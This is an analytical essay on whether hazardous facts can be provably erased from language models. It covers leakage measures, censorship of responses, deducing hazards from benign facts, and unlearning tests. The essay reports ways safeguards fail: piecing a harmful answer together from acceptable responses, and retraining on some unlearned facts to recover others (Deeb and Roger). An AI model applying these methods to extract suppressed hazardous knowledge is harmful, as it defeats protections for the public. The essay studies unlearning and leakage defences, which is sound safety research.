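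The limit can be reached if the data have the same distribution within each group, apart from the names of the values. For example, suppose words in one group have representation 1 or 2, words in the other have 3 or 4, and all four are equally likely. The eraser can merge 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Anyone who sees the result learns 1 of the original 2 bits and nothing about the group. If the groups have different distributions, perfect erasure is still possible, but less information remains than the limit allows.

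In tests on synthetic data, existing linear methods kept a lot of information but leaked the concept. Two non-linear methods erased the concept but also destroyed much of the other information. The paper's method erased the concept completely and, when the groups had equal distributions, reached the limit. For real text representations, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the proof of perfect erasure no longer applies, although their method still leaked less than the alternatives.

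It would be easy to read too much into this limit. The proof doesn't need the data to determine the concept, so the same inequality holds for training data and weights:

I(W;D) ≤ H(D|F) = H(D) − I(D;F).

The training data cannot carry more information about F than F contains. A yes-or-no fact contains at most 1 bit, so the limit is at most 1 bit below the total entropy of a corpus that may contain trillions of words. This doesn't show that perfect erasure would make a model useless. The limit measures only the number of bits, and some bits matter much more to users than others. The 60 percent ceiling on accuracy about B is more informative because it concerns a question that someone might ask.

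### Facts that are independent of everything else

For some facts, a model can carry zero information without losing any usefulness. If a computer generates a password at random, and neither the password nor anything computed from it ever enters the training data, the data are independent of the password. I(D;F) is then zero, and by the data-processing inequality so is I(W;F). The model can still learn everything in the data. Rassouli and Gündüz mention a matching special case, in which X and Y are independent and the best release is Y itself.

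The same is true of a birthday that someone picks at random for a fictional person. Such birthdays are convenient for unlearning experiments because a model can't infer them from anything else. But a real birthday is partly predictable, because a person's first name and the year she finished school are clues to her year of birth. A password that a person chose herself may also be partly predictable, because people tend to choose words and dates that mean something to them.

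Training a model from scratch without the documents that contain an arbitrary fact leaves it with zero information about that fact, provided the developer finds every copy and trace. Editing an existing model gives no such assurance, because the edit may miss something that the original training left behind.

Some dangerous facts, such as the access code to a secure building, are arbitrary in this sense. But most knowledge of how to build or do something dangerous follows from how the world works, as does much of the harmless text in the training data.

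### What a small leak allows

For other facts, the obvious compromise is to allow a small leak. Instead of requiring I(W;F) = 0, a developer could require

I(W;F) ≤ ε

for some small number of bits, ε.

Allowing a small leak does let a release be more useful. *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage* (2022) gives the corresponding limit on how much information a release can carry about the data as H(Y|X) + ε, where ε is the permitted leakage, so each extra bit of leakage raises the limit by 1 bit. When the best release with no leak is well below the limit, a small leak can add much more than 1 bit of information per bit leaked. In another example from Rassouli and Gündüz, the first tiny leak about X allows at least 43 times as much additional information about Y.

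How much a leak of ε bits helps an adversary depends on how many answers F could have. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a limit. Let N be the number of possible answers and e the probability that the adversary's best guess is wrong. Then

h(e) + e log₂(N − 1) ≥ H(F) − I(W;F),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that has probability e of being yes. The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains after the adversary has studied the weights. If a lot of uncertainty remains, she must often be wrong.

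For a yes-or-no fact, N is 2 and the second term disappears. For a fact with 2²⁰ equally likely answers, a little over a million, log₂(N − 1) is almost exactly 20. Solving the inequality gives the highest possible chance of a correct guess in each case:

| Permitted leak | Yes-or-no fact | Fact with 2²⁰ answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.001 bits | 51.9% | 0.017% |
| 0.01 bits | 55.9% | 0.11% |
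| 0.1 bits | 68.4% | 0.85% |
| 1 bit | 100% | 6.8% |

For a single yes-or-no fact, a limit of 0.001 bits on the leak is reassuring, because an adversary can guess only slightly better than a coin flip. But when the leak is already small, making it a hundred times smaller reduces the adversary's advantage over a coin flip by only a factor of ten.

For the fact with a million possible answers, the limits are more worrying than they look. A leak of 0.01 bits is one two-thousandth of the information in the fact, but it could raise the chance of guessing correctly from less than 1 in a million to about 1 in 900.

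### Average leaks and worst cases

Small leaks can allow such large improvements because mutual information is an average. Two models can carry the same number of bits about F and pose very different dangers.

As an illustration, suppose F has 2²⁰ equally likely answers, and consider two ways of training a model. The first always produces weights that rule out half of the answers. This leaves 524,288 possibilities, and an adversary's chance of a correct guess rises from about 1 in a million to about 2 in a million. The second produces weights that reveal nothing in 95 percent of training runs and the complete answer in the other 5 percent, depending on chance events that have nothing to do with F. Its mutual information is

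0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0 = 1 bit,

the same as for the first.

A limit of 1 bit on I(W;F) applies to the average over possible training runs, but a developer may train and release only one model. The limit still allows that model to reveal all 20 bits to anyone who can read its weights, even if other runs would have revealed nothing.

*Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2017) notes that mutual information, though intuitively reasonable as a measure of leakage, doesn't give a clear guarantee about what an adversary can do. The paper instead measures leakage by how much a release improves the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly.

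That measure is easier to interpret, but it can miss information. Suppose an adversary believes that F is yes with 90 percent probability, and a model gives the right answer about F 80 percent of the time. If the model answers no, her confidence in yes drops only to 69 percent, so she still guesses yes. Her chance of guessing correctly therefore stays at 90 percent, even though the answer carries about 0.1 bits about F. Asoodeh and colleagues point out that zero leakage by their measure doesn't imply independence. The information it misses could matter a great deal if she later combines it with information from elsewhere.

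A stricter measure, maximal leakage, avoids this problem. For each set of weights w that training might produce, take the highest probability that w has under any possible answer. Add these probabilities up and take the logarithm:

log₂ Σ max P(w|f),

where the sum runs over w and the maximum over f. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that the result is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It limits how much the adversary's chance of a correct guess can grow, whether she is guessing F itself or anything that depends on it.

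Maximal leakage distinguishes the two ways of training. It is 1 bit for the model that always rules out half of the answers and about 15.7 bits for the one that occasionally reveals the whole answer. A leakage of 15.7 bits means that the chance of guessing the answer correctly rises by a factor of about 52,000, from roughly 1 in a million to 5 percent.

A developer could set a stricter limit on what each possible set of weights reveals, rather than on the total or the average. Rassouli and Gündüz express such a condition as a limit on the divergence between the observer's beliefs before and after each possible release. The model that reveals the whole answer would exceed any limit below 20 bits, no matter how rarely training produced it.

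None of these alternative measures makes zero leakage easier to achieve in the sense that matters here. Calmon and colleagues note that their condition for perfect privacy applies to any measure for which perfect privacy means independence. Switching measures affects only which small leaks a developer tolerates.

### Limiting what the answers reveal

A developer who keeps the weights private and only lets people ask the model questions could instead limit what the answers reveal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for language models in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They are concerned that someone may be able to piece together a harmful answer from individually acceptable responses.

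Their measure, expected impermissible information leakage, resembles mutual information but counts only changes in the adversary's confidence in answers she shouldn't have. If the responses convince her of a harmless wrong answer, that doesn't count as a leak. An information censorship mechanism sits between the model and the user and keeps this leakage below ε for every choice of k queries and for every set of prior beliefs the developer has considered.

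The definition covers the worst case over questions and adversaries, but it averages over the model's possible responses. It therefore doesn't rule out a system that usually reveals nothing but rarely reveals everything. The guarantee also doesn't cover an adversary whose prior knowledge the developer overlooked.

Leaks accumulate as the adversary asks more questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each response alone leaks at most ε bits, then k responses leak at most

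kε + a term for the dependence between responses.

The extra term measures how strongly each response is related to the earlier ones once the answer to the harmful question is known. It is zero if the responses are independent given that answer, as the 101 indicators are. Each indicator carries about 0.03 bits about F, so the formula allows a total of about 2.9 bits. F contains only 1 bit, so here the formula gives no protection.

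The dependence term matters when responses are harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose one response is a random bit R, and another is R if F is no and the opposite of R if F is yes. Each response alone looks like a coin flip and carries zero bits about F. Together they reveal F completely, because F is yes exactly when the two differ. Limiting each response to zero bits would not prevent this leak, which appears entirely in the dependence term.

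A limit on the weights doesn't have this problem, because no number of questions can extract more than I(W;F) bits about F. But the developer of a useful model can't easily make I(W;F) small, which is why one would consider censoring the responses.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that keeps leakage within any chosen limit ε. It returns the model's real response with probability t, and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty string. The mechanism sets t to ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing response, or to 1 if that response is already within the limit. If empty responses are worthless to users, the system's usefulness falls to t times its original level.

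A system held to a small leak may rarely give a real response. Suppose, for example, that the most revealing query would leak 0.42 bits and the developer allows 0.01 bits per query. The system then gives a real response about one time in 42. If she wants to keep the total below 0.01 bits over 100 queries, and the dependence term is zero, that falls to about one time in 4,200. She could leave queries that leak less than the limit uncensored, but she would first have to know which ones they are.

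This mechanism is crude, and a better one might withhold less. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also prove a bound that applies to every mechanism that meets the limit. Consider a benign user who wants to know the answer to some question of her own. The amount she can learn from a response is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the permitted leak, ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about her question if the answer to the harmful question were known
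- whatever the response reveals about permissible answers to the harmful question

The bound must hold for every harmful question on the developer's list, so the harmful question most closely related to the user's own may limit her most.

In the example with B and F, someone who knows F still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B. If ε is 0.01, a benign user who asks about B can learn at most 0.48 bits plus the third quantity. She would learn 0.71 bits from the uncensored model, which is right about B 95 percent of the time. The third quantity can make the bound much looser, because responses that only make an adversary more confident in permissible answers don't count against the limit.

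Under the bound, a user can learn the full answer to a question that is unrelated to any harmful one. The bound limits how much users can learn from legitimate questions that are closely related to harmful ones, such as those asked by people who defend computer networks against attack.

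## What happens when the hazardous fact can be deduced from harmless ones?

Correlated benign facts make F more or less likely, but some sets of benign facts imply it, as a person's dates of birth and death imply her age when she died. Let E be such a set. Anyone who knows E and reasons correctly has no uncertainty left about F, so H(F|E) = 0.

The zero-information definition assumes an observer who can reason without limit. If the weights determine the harmless facts E, the observer can read E from them and deduce the hazardous fact F. Then H(F|W) = 0, so I(W;F) = H(F). The weights therefore carry all the information about F, even if nobody has ever made the deduction.

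### Storing a product and storing its factors

Suppose someone picks two different two-digit primes at random and announces only their product. There are 21 two-digit primes, which make 210 pairs, so the pair F has log₂ 210 = 7.71 bits of entropy. She picks 83 and 97 and announces 8051. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the product determines the pair.

Suppose one model's weights store the product, 8051, and nothing else about the two primes. A second model's weights also store the factors, which the model outputs on request. The unlimited observer becomes certain of the factors from either set of weights, so I(W;F) is 7.71 − 0 = 7.71 bits for both models.

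A more sophisticated measure of leakage would not distinguish the two models, because the observer can compute what either one stores from what the other stores, by multiplying in one direction and factoring in the other. The data-processing inequality therefore applies both ways, so both models carry the same amount of information about F. Maximal leakage, the stricter measure described earlier, is also 7.71 bits for both.

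This verdict is reasonable for 8051. Someone who notices that 8051 equals 90² − 7² can factor it in her head as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The verdict is less reasonable for larger numbers such as RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public set of factoring challenges. RSA-250 is the product of two 125-digit primes. According to the French computer science laboratory LORIA, factoring it took roughly 2,700 core-years, meaning the work one processor core would do in 2,700 years. UC San Diego adds that the team spread the work over tens of thousands of machines for a few months. A laptop can multiply the two primes in far less than a thousandth of a second.

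The team finished in February 2020. Suppose a model had memorised the 250 digits a year earlier. If we imagine the two primes as chosen at random, the pair has a little over 800 bits of entropy, and that model already carried every one of them. By this measure, 2,700 core-years of work added nothing to what its weights revealed. (RSA-250 is no longer the record. According to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, describes it as the largest RSA number factored so far.)

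Encryption gives the same result. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider a message encrypted with RSA, a system in which anyone may know the encryption key but only the recipient has the decryption key. An observer with the public key and infinite computation can recover the message, so the encrypted and readable texts carry identical Shannon information about anything one might predict. A model whose weights held a hazardous document only in encrypted form, together with the public key, would therefore fail the zero-information definition as badly as a model that reproduced the document.

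Deduction can also rule out partial information about the benign fact that correlation would allow. A model with no information about F could still be right 60 percent of the time about a benign fact that agreed with F 90 percent of the time. In the factoring example, a model with no information about the factors must also have none about the product, not even its final digit. This is because the product is computable from the factors, so I(W;E) can be no larger than I(W;F). The example is extreme because the product and the factors determine each other. If F were only whether the larger factor exceeds 90, a model could keep any information about the product that doesn't help answer that question.

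### A definition that no model meets, or that every model meets

A defender of the definition might reply that E is public knowledge. Nobody would blame a model for storing 8051, so an analyst should measure only what the weights add for someone who already knows the product. Conditional mutual information does this:

I(W;F|E) = H(F|E) − H(F|W,E).

The first term is zero because E implies F. The second is zero because also learning the weights cannot make the observer less certain. The difference is therefore zero for every possible model, so a model that prints 83 and 97 on request passes, as does one that stores only the product.

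Every model that encodes E fails the definition if the observer starts without side information, and every model passes if she starts with E, so the definition doesn't usefully distinguish between models.

Starting her somewhere in between does not help. Let S be any side information at all. As long as the weights determine E, the observer who has both S and W is certain of F, so

I(W;F|S) = H(F|S) − 0 = H(F|S).

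The right-hand side does not mention the weights. The score depends on what the observer knew beforehand and is the same for every model that knows E. In the illustration:

| What the observer already knows | Bits from the model that stores only 8051 | Bits from the model that also stores 83 and 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Only how the primes were chosen | 7.71 | 7.71 |
| The larger factor | 3.64 (average over all pairs) | 3.64 (average over all pairs) |
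| The product | 0 | 0 |

Allowing a small leak fails for the same reason, because any limit that excludes one model excludes the other. The measure I(W;F|D), which subtracts what the benign data D imply, already looked too lenient because it passed the model that knew the 101 indicators, and it passes every model when D contains E.

If F follows from two premises together but from neither alone, a developer could instead try to break the deduction by removing one of them. This is sometimes practical, as when only a short list of documents contains that premise. But the premise is benign by assumption, so users may have good reasons to want it, and F may also follow from other premises. The deduction can also work when the model holds the premises imperfectly. An observer who can read E correctly from the weights 95 percent of the time can deduce F correctly at least as often.

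### Measuring the shortest program instead

Probability might seem to be part of the trouble. The primes in the illustration had entropy only because someone chose them at random. The factors of 8051 are a fixed mathematical fact, so they have no entropy, and every model carries zero bits about them.

Kolmogorov complexity avoids this, because it applies to a single string of symbols without any distribution over alternatives. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x and halts, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it receives y as input. A developer might then say that F is absent from a particular set of weights w if having w does not shorten the program:

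K(F|w) ≈ K(F).

The condition can only be approximate. Translating programs between languages can change their length by some constant, so a difference of exactly zero in one language may not be zero in another.

This version suits a developer, who has one finished model and one fact. But it measures only the program's length, not its running time. Given RSA-250, a program can find the factors by dividing the number by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. That takes a line or two of code. The smaller factor is about 3 × 10¹²⁴, so a machine that did a billion billion divisions per second would need about 10⁹⁹ years. The program still satisfies the definition, because it would eventually halt with the right answer.

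Measuring information by program length instead of probability leads to the same dilemma. One short program can factor numbers of any size, so for large enough products its length is negligible next to the length of the factors, and K(F|E) is close to zero. A model that stores the product then fails. If the developer counts the product as side information, K(F|E) is negligible even without the weights, and every model passes.

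### The scandal of deduction

In the early 1950s, the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed that the information in a statement consists of the possibilities it rules out. A statement P with probability Pr(P) carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits. In the illustration, "the product is 8051" and "the factors are 83 and 97" both rule out the same 209 of the 210 pairs. Each carries 7.71 bits, and someone who has accepted the first gains no information from the second.

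*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) explains why no valid argument adds information to its premises. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a logical truth. Logical truths rule out no possibilities, so they carry no information, and deduction can't add any. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. He argued that deductive reasoning must give us new information in some sense, "for what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

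One response was to accept the result and call the novelty psychological. Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that the Pythagorean theorem adds nothing new to the postulates it follows from, though it may surprise us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), Bar-Hillel and Carnap also set aside psychological information, which their theory was not designed to capture. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help a developer, who needs to know whether an adversary can actually reach the conclusion.

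Ludwig Wittgenstein answered that a suitable notation would let us see by inspection that a conclusion follows. A truth table is such a notation for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It has one row for each way the basic statements could be true or false. D'Agostino and Floridi object that this takes too much computation to be practical, since each additional basic statement doubles the number of rows.

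Hintikka's own answer, in *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970) and later work, distinguishes two quantities. Depth information is what Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured. Deduction never increases it, and no procedure can calculate it in general. Surface information is calculable, and it increases when an argument has to introduce individuals that the premises don't mention.

The distinction is the right one for hazardous facts, since it separates what the premises imply from what someone has worked out so far, but the measure doesn't capture that difference for every deduction. Only some deductions in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic, yield any surface information, and deductions within propositional logic yield none. Factoring can be put in propositional logic. A computer multiplies with circuits of yes-or-no gates, so "these two numbers multiply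 to give RSA-250" can be written as a very long propositional formula, from which the digits of the factors follow. Hintikka's measure would therefore also give zero for the 2,700 core-years of computation.

D'Agostino and Floridi start from that gap. Deciding whether a propositional formula is a logical truth is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a very large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. If they are right, there is no practical way to always tell whether a set of premises "contains" a conclusion, even in the simplest logic. D'Agostino and Floridi conclude that the usual notion of information content is too strong.

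D'Agostino and Floridi replace ordinary propositional logic with a series of weaker logics, ranked by how much they let a reasoner temporarily suppose. For example, to get from the premises "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R" to R, a reasoner has to suppose that P is true, which the premises do not state, derive R, and then do the same for Q. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions virtual information. Their most basic logic allows none, and a computer can check its inferences quickly. Each further level allows more deeply nested suppositions and requires more computation, and together the levels approach ordinary propositional logic. On this account, a deduction is informative if it needs virtual information, and the depth it needs is a rough guide to its difficulty. However, the account covers only arguments written in logical notation, and nobody has the contents of a neural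 network in that form.

### Logical omniscience

The same idealisation appears in theories of knowledge. In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, someone usually counts as knowing a statement if it is true in every possible world that her information leaves open. Anything that follows from what she knows is also true in all those worlds, so she counts as knowing it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls this the problem of logical omniscience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives a counterexample. Any proposition entails a complicated theorem of logic, but a person who knows the proposition may never have thought of the theorem. Hintikka wrote in 1962 that someone who knows p may fail to see that p entails q.

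One later reply, which Hintikka took up in the 1970s, weakens the theory by allowing "impossible" possible worlds. Someone who has not factored 8051 may treat a world in which it is prime as a real possibility, although that world contains a hidden contradiction. Ruling that world out then counts as learning something. But the theorist has to decide which contradictions a reasoner may overlook, and an analyst of a language model has no obvious basis for that choice.

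Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in the 1980s, keeps omniscience for implicit knowledge only. A person knows something explicitly if she knows it implicitly and is also aware of it. Unlike mutual information, this distinguishes a model that stores only the product, and so knows the factors implicitly, from a model that prints the factors, and so knows them explicitly. But it treats 8051 and RSA-250 alike. A developer would be unwise to take comfort from a model's knowledge being implicit when a schoolchild could make it explicit with a calculator. She needs a measure of how much work it takes to get from the premises to the conclusion.

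### What AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess

Finzi and colleagues apply the old puzzle to machine learning. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its inputs were the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which a short program can describe. Yet training produced a network with megabytes of weights that plays better than any human.

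Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories of information both imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Applying a fixed procedure to data cannot increase its Shannon information. The trained network's Kolmogorov complexity is small because a short program containing the rules and the training procedure would eventually output it. Finzi and colleagues reply that when people say AlphaZero gained new insights into chess, they don't mean information in either sense. They attribute the mismatch to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation, and propose measures for observers with limited time instead.

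Let F be the best move in a difficult chess position. F follows from the rules, so a model that has only memorised the rulebook and a model that plays like AlphaZero have the same score for F, whatever side information the observer starts with. The second model would still be much more useful to someone preparing for a match.

Finzi and colleagues also tested what limited learners can do with facts that follow from one another. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change together according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The starting row fully determines the result, so for an unlimited observer the answer has zero entropy under every rule. The models' experience was quite different:

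| Rule | Entropy of the result, given the starting row | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | The models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly |
| 54 | 0 | The models improved slowly and kept improving |
| 30 | 0 | The models made no progress |

A smaller test used four steps of the rule 30 automaton, with some of the starting cells hidden. The computation a model needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as you would expect if the model was trying every way of filling them in.

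We can't infer much from these toy problems about how hard it would be to deduce a real hazardous fact. But they do show that when F follows from E, deducing F can range from easy to impossible for a trained model.

Shannon built his theory for communication, where the receiver's computing time doesn't matter. Xu and colleagues consider the data-processing inequality desirable for analysing communication but less appropriate for machine learning, where processing data makes it more usable. Mutual information is a sound measure, but it doesn't measure what the developer wants to know.

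### How much hazardous knowledge is deducible?

The dilemma concerns hazardous facts that can be deduced from harmless ones, but much hazardous knowledge can't be deduced this way. For example, an adversary may need a result that can only be found by experiment, or a skill that comes only with practice.

A final version of the factoring example shows the difference between deduction and experiment. Suppose a procedure requires the two prime factors and also a dial setting that people can find only by testing. The setting is equally likely to be any of 100 values, so it adds 6.64 bits, and F now has 14.36 bits.

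| What the weights store | Bits about F, without side information | Bits about F, given the product |
|---|---|---|
| The product | 7.71 | 0 |
| The product and the factors | 7.71 | 0 |
| The product and the setting | 14.36 | 6.64 |
| The product, the factors and the setting | 14.36 | 6.64 |

Given the product, the measure now detects whether the model has the experimental result, but not whether it has the factors. For hazardous knowledge of this mixed kind, the conditional definition could rule out leaked measurements while permitting any amount of help with the reasoning.

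How much of a hazardous fact can be deduced from harmless ones depends on the field. A security flaw in a program follows largely from the program's code and how the computer runs it. If a model has memorised the code of a widely used program, an unlimited observer can deduce the program's flaws, including those no one has found yet. In contrast, little or nothing about access codes and other arbitrary facts can be deduced from harmless facts.

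It is harder to say whether laboratory results can be deduced from harmless facts. Chemists measure melting points because calculating them from the laws of physics is difficult, but an observer with unlimited computing power could do the calculation. Finzi and colleagues similarly argue that if the processes that produce natural data could in principle be simulated, simulated data could have replaced all of it. For this observer, a physics textbook may imply a good deal of experimental chemistry. The definition would then be least informative in the cases where real adversaries depend most on experiments.

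Practical skill raises a separate difficulty. Logicians often say that a person knows how to reach a goal if there is a particular plan she knows will work in every situation her information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes a patient who needs one of two medicines, depending on the cause of the symptoms. The doctors cannot know which to give until someone does a test, however well they reason. The same entry distinguishes knowing how to swim from knowing how to learn to swim by hiring a coach.

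Some laboratory work, like swimming, takes practice to learn. A model's weights can contain a description of a technique, but a reader may still need months of practice to perform it, and neither I(W;F) nor a deduction from E represents that practice. The dilemma therefore applies most directly to hazards that consist of text or code, and least to those that depend on manual skill.

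## Could anyone measure the information left in a trained model?

The zero-information definition gives sensible results at least for facts like an access code, which nobody can deduce from harmless facts. To apply it to a trained model, an auditor would have to measure I(W;F) or show that it lies below some limit. She could do neither by studying the model, even with access to the weights and a very large amount of computing power.

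### One model from one world

Mutual information is a property of a distribution over worlds and training runs, but the auditor has only one model from one world. She can learn almost nothing about that distribution from a single pair of fact and weights, just as she couldn't learn whether a die is loaded from a single roll.

If the fact is invented, a developer can produce more pairs of fact and weights by picking a fictional person's birth year at random, training a model on it, applying an unlearning method, recording the weights and repeating the process with a new year. Treutlein and colleagues did something similar when they trained 32 models on flips of biased coins and checked whether the models revealed the bias. Nobody can do this for a real fact such as the founding year of the WHO.

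Small leaks are hard to detect even with invented facts. In an earlier illustration, a weak correlation let an observer guess a yes-or-no fact correctly 50.2 percent of the time. The developer would have to train about 250,000 models to distinguish that from coin flipping with reasonable confidence.

An easier approach uses many facts in one model in place of many worlds. If an unlearning method treats 157 similar facts alike, the share that an extractor recovers gives some indication of how much the weights reveal about a typical one. Researchers who test unlearning usually do this. However, the result is an average over facts, so the auditor may miss one fully exposed fact if the other 156 are gone.

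### Tests can show presence but not absence

Any extractor that beats guessing proves that the weights carry some information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use a standard inequality to say how much. They apply it to grammatical labels and a network's internal states, but it works equally well for facts and weights. Suppose an extractor q looks at the weights and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its cross-entropy, H_q(F|W), is the average of −log₂ q(true answer). No extractor can have a cross-entropy below the true conditional entropy, so

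I(W;F) ≥ H(F) − H_q(F|W).

Suppose an extractor predicts a yes-or-no fact correctly 60 percent of the time and assigns its answers 60 percent probability. The weights then carry at least 0.03 bits about the fact. They could carry the full bit, because a better extractor might be right every time. To certify that the information is absent, the auditor needs an upper bound on the mutual information, which requires showing that every possible extractor would leave the fact uncertain.

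McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that even lower bounds have a ceiling. They consider any method that takes N samples of two variables and returns a number that, with 99 percent confidence, doesn't exceed the mutual information, whatever the distribution. With 50 or more samples, such a method will almost always return at most

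2 ln N + 5 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. If N sampled values are all different, they may come from an unlimited range, or from a range of some modest multiple of N² values, where repeats are still rare. The sample can't rule out the smaller range, so a cautious estimate of entropy can't exceed the maximum for that range, which is roughly 2 ln N nats plus a constant. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a cautious estimate of it has the same ceiling.

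With 1,000 trained models as samples, an auditor could not certify in this way that the weights carry more than about 27 bits. Certifying 800 bits, roughly the entropy of the two factors of RSA-250, would require about 10¹¹⁹ models.

This limit matters less for hazardous facts than one might expect from those numbers. It applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, but anyone who uses the zero-information definition has to assign probabilities to the possible answers, which fixes the entropy H(F). They then only have to estimate the cross-entropy, and McAllester and Stratos show that ordinary sampling does this well. A fact of one or two bits is also far below the limit.

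The main obstacle is finding an upper bound on the information. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 models, no two with the same weights, and a yes-or-no answer for each. The answers might be coin flips unrelated to the weights, in which case the mutual information between weights and answers is 0 bits. Or a fixed rule without any pattern might assign "yes" to half of all possible sets of weights and "no" to the rest, so that the weights determine the answer and the mutual information is 1 bit. In both cases she sees 1,000 different sets of weights and a patternless string of answers, so no statistical test can tell the cases apart.

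The patternless rule is contrived, but weights that held the answer in encrypted form would look much the same to anyone without the key. An auditor could exclude such cases by assuming that the answer, if present, is reasonably easy to read, but that assumes a limit on the extractor. McAllester and Stratos make a similar point about entropy in general. They consider it infeasible to prove lower bounds on entropy, which they describe as "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", because someone might always build a model that predicts the data much better than today's models do.

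They also propose an estimator without guarantees, which takes the difference between two estimated entropies. On artificial data where the true mutual information was 106 nats, it gave 104, while rival estimators gave between 5 and 62. On real text, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled pairs. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second estimate was off by at least 2.4 bits. That error is small next to 120 bits, but too large for an auditor who wants to know whether a model carries one bit or none.

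Knowing how a model was made can give an upper bound on how much information it contains about a fact, as with a random password that never entered the training data. But that argument relies on the developer's records and doesn't help with a fact the model once learned.

### When a network has no randomness

Mutual information is also a poor measure for networks that compute without randomness. Suppose a network receives a real number between 0 and 1 and doubles it. Anyone who sees the exact result can recover all of the input's infinitely many digits, so the mutual information is infinite. It is also infinite if the network multiplies the input by a millionth or applies any other reversible operation. Computers store only finitely many digits, so the actual figure is finite, but it depends largely on the number format.

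I(W;F) can't exceed H(F), so it is finite when F has finitely many possible answers, but it can still be uninformative. Suppose an observer has the training code, the random seed (the number that determines every random step) and all the training documents, except for the year in the one sentence that says when the WHO was founded. She thinks 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, so she runs the training and unlearning once with each. If the computation is reproducible, the run with the correct year ends with exactly the weights she was given. The model therefore carries a full bit about the year for her, unless both runs end with exactly the same weights.

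An observer who doesn't know the seed may learn almost nothing from the same model. Suppose the only trace of the founding year is a tiny shift in one weight. If nothing else varies, the shift reveals the year and the weights carry 1 bit. If random variation typically moves that weight a thousand times as far as the year does, the weights carry about two ten-millionths of a bit. The amount of information depends on what the analyst counts as random, and inspecting the weights can't settle that.

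### Retraining on some forgotten facts to recover others

Nobody can compute the quantity in Deeb and Roger's definition, so they use a substitute test. They randomly split the facts that a model should forget into two parts, T and V. After the developer has made the model unlearn both parts, an attacker who knows only T trains the model on T, and the researchers then test the model on V.

The facts are meant to be independent, so learning T shouldn't teach the model anything about V. If unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, training on T may undo that tendency and bring back the facts in V too. The attacker can train for a long time without the risk of reteaching the answers, unlike in earlier tests that retrained models on the forgotten facts themselves.

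Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and when they happened | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into categories with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, without near-duplicates | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Extra fine-tuning |

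In each case, T had 628 multiple-choice questions and V had 157. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The researchers tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the text it should forget and higher probability to other text. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations. The third method trains the model on the incorrect options. The researchers set the strength of each method so that accuracy on knowledge worth keeping fell by no more than 5 percent.

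They measured success by a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. For the three datasets of facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Making RMU stronger didn't help much, since accuracy on the Years questions remained high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on knowledge worth keeping to 25 percent.

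Deeb and Roger chose the best of six learning rates and six rounds of training by accuracy on V, which inflates the results a little but can't explain a return to nearly the original accuracy. When they ran the attack on a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, its best score was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

In another check, they made sure the information would still be there. They taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning while changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, although unlearning had not changed the layers trained on them. Training on T raised it to 83 percent.

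The main result for birthdays is different, and it changed after the first version of the paper, in which retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on incorrect options, but still high for RMU. If the model knew nearly every birthday before unlearning, 35 percent is close to the score of the model that had never seen them.

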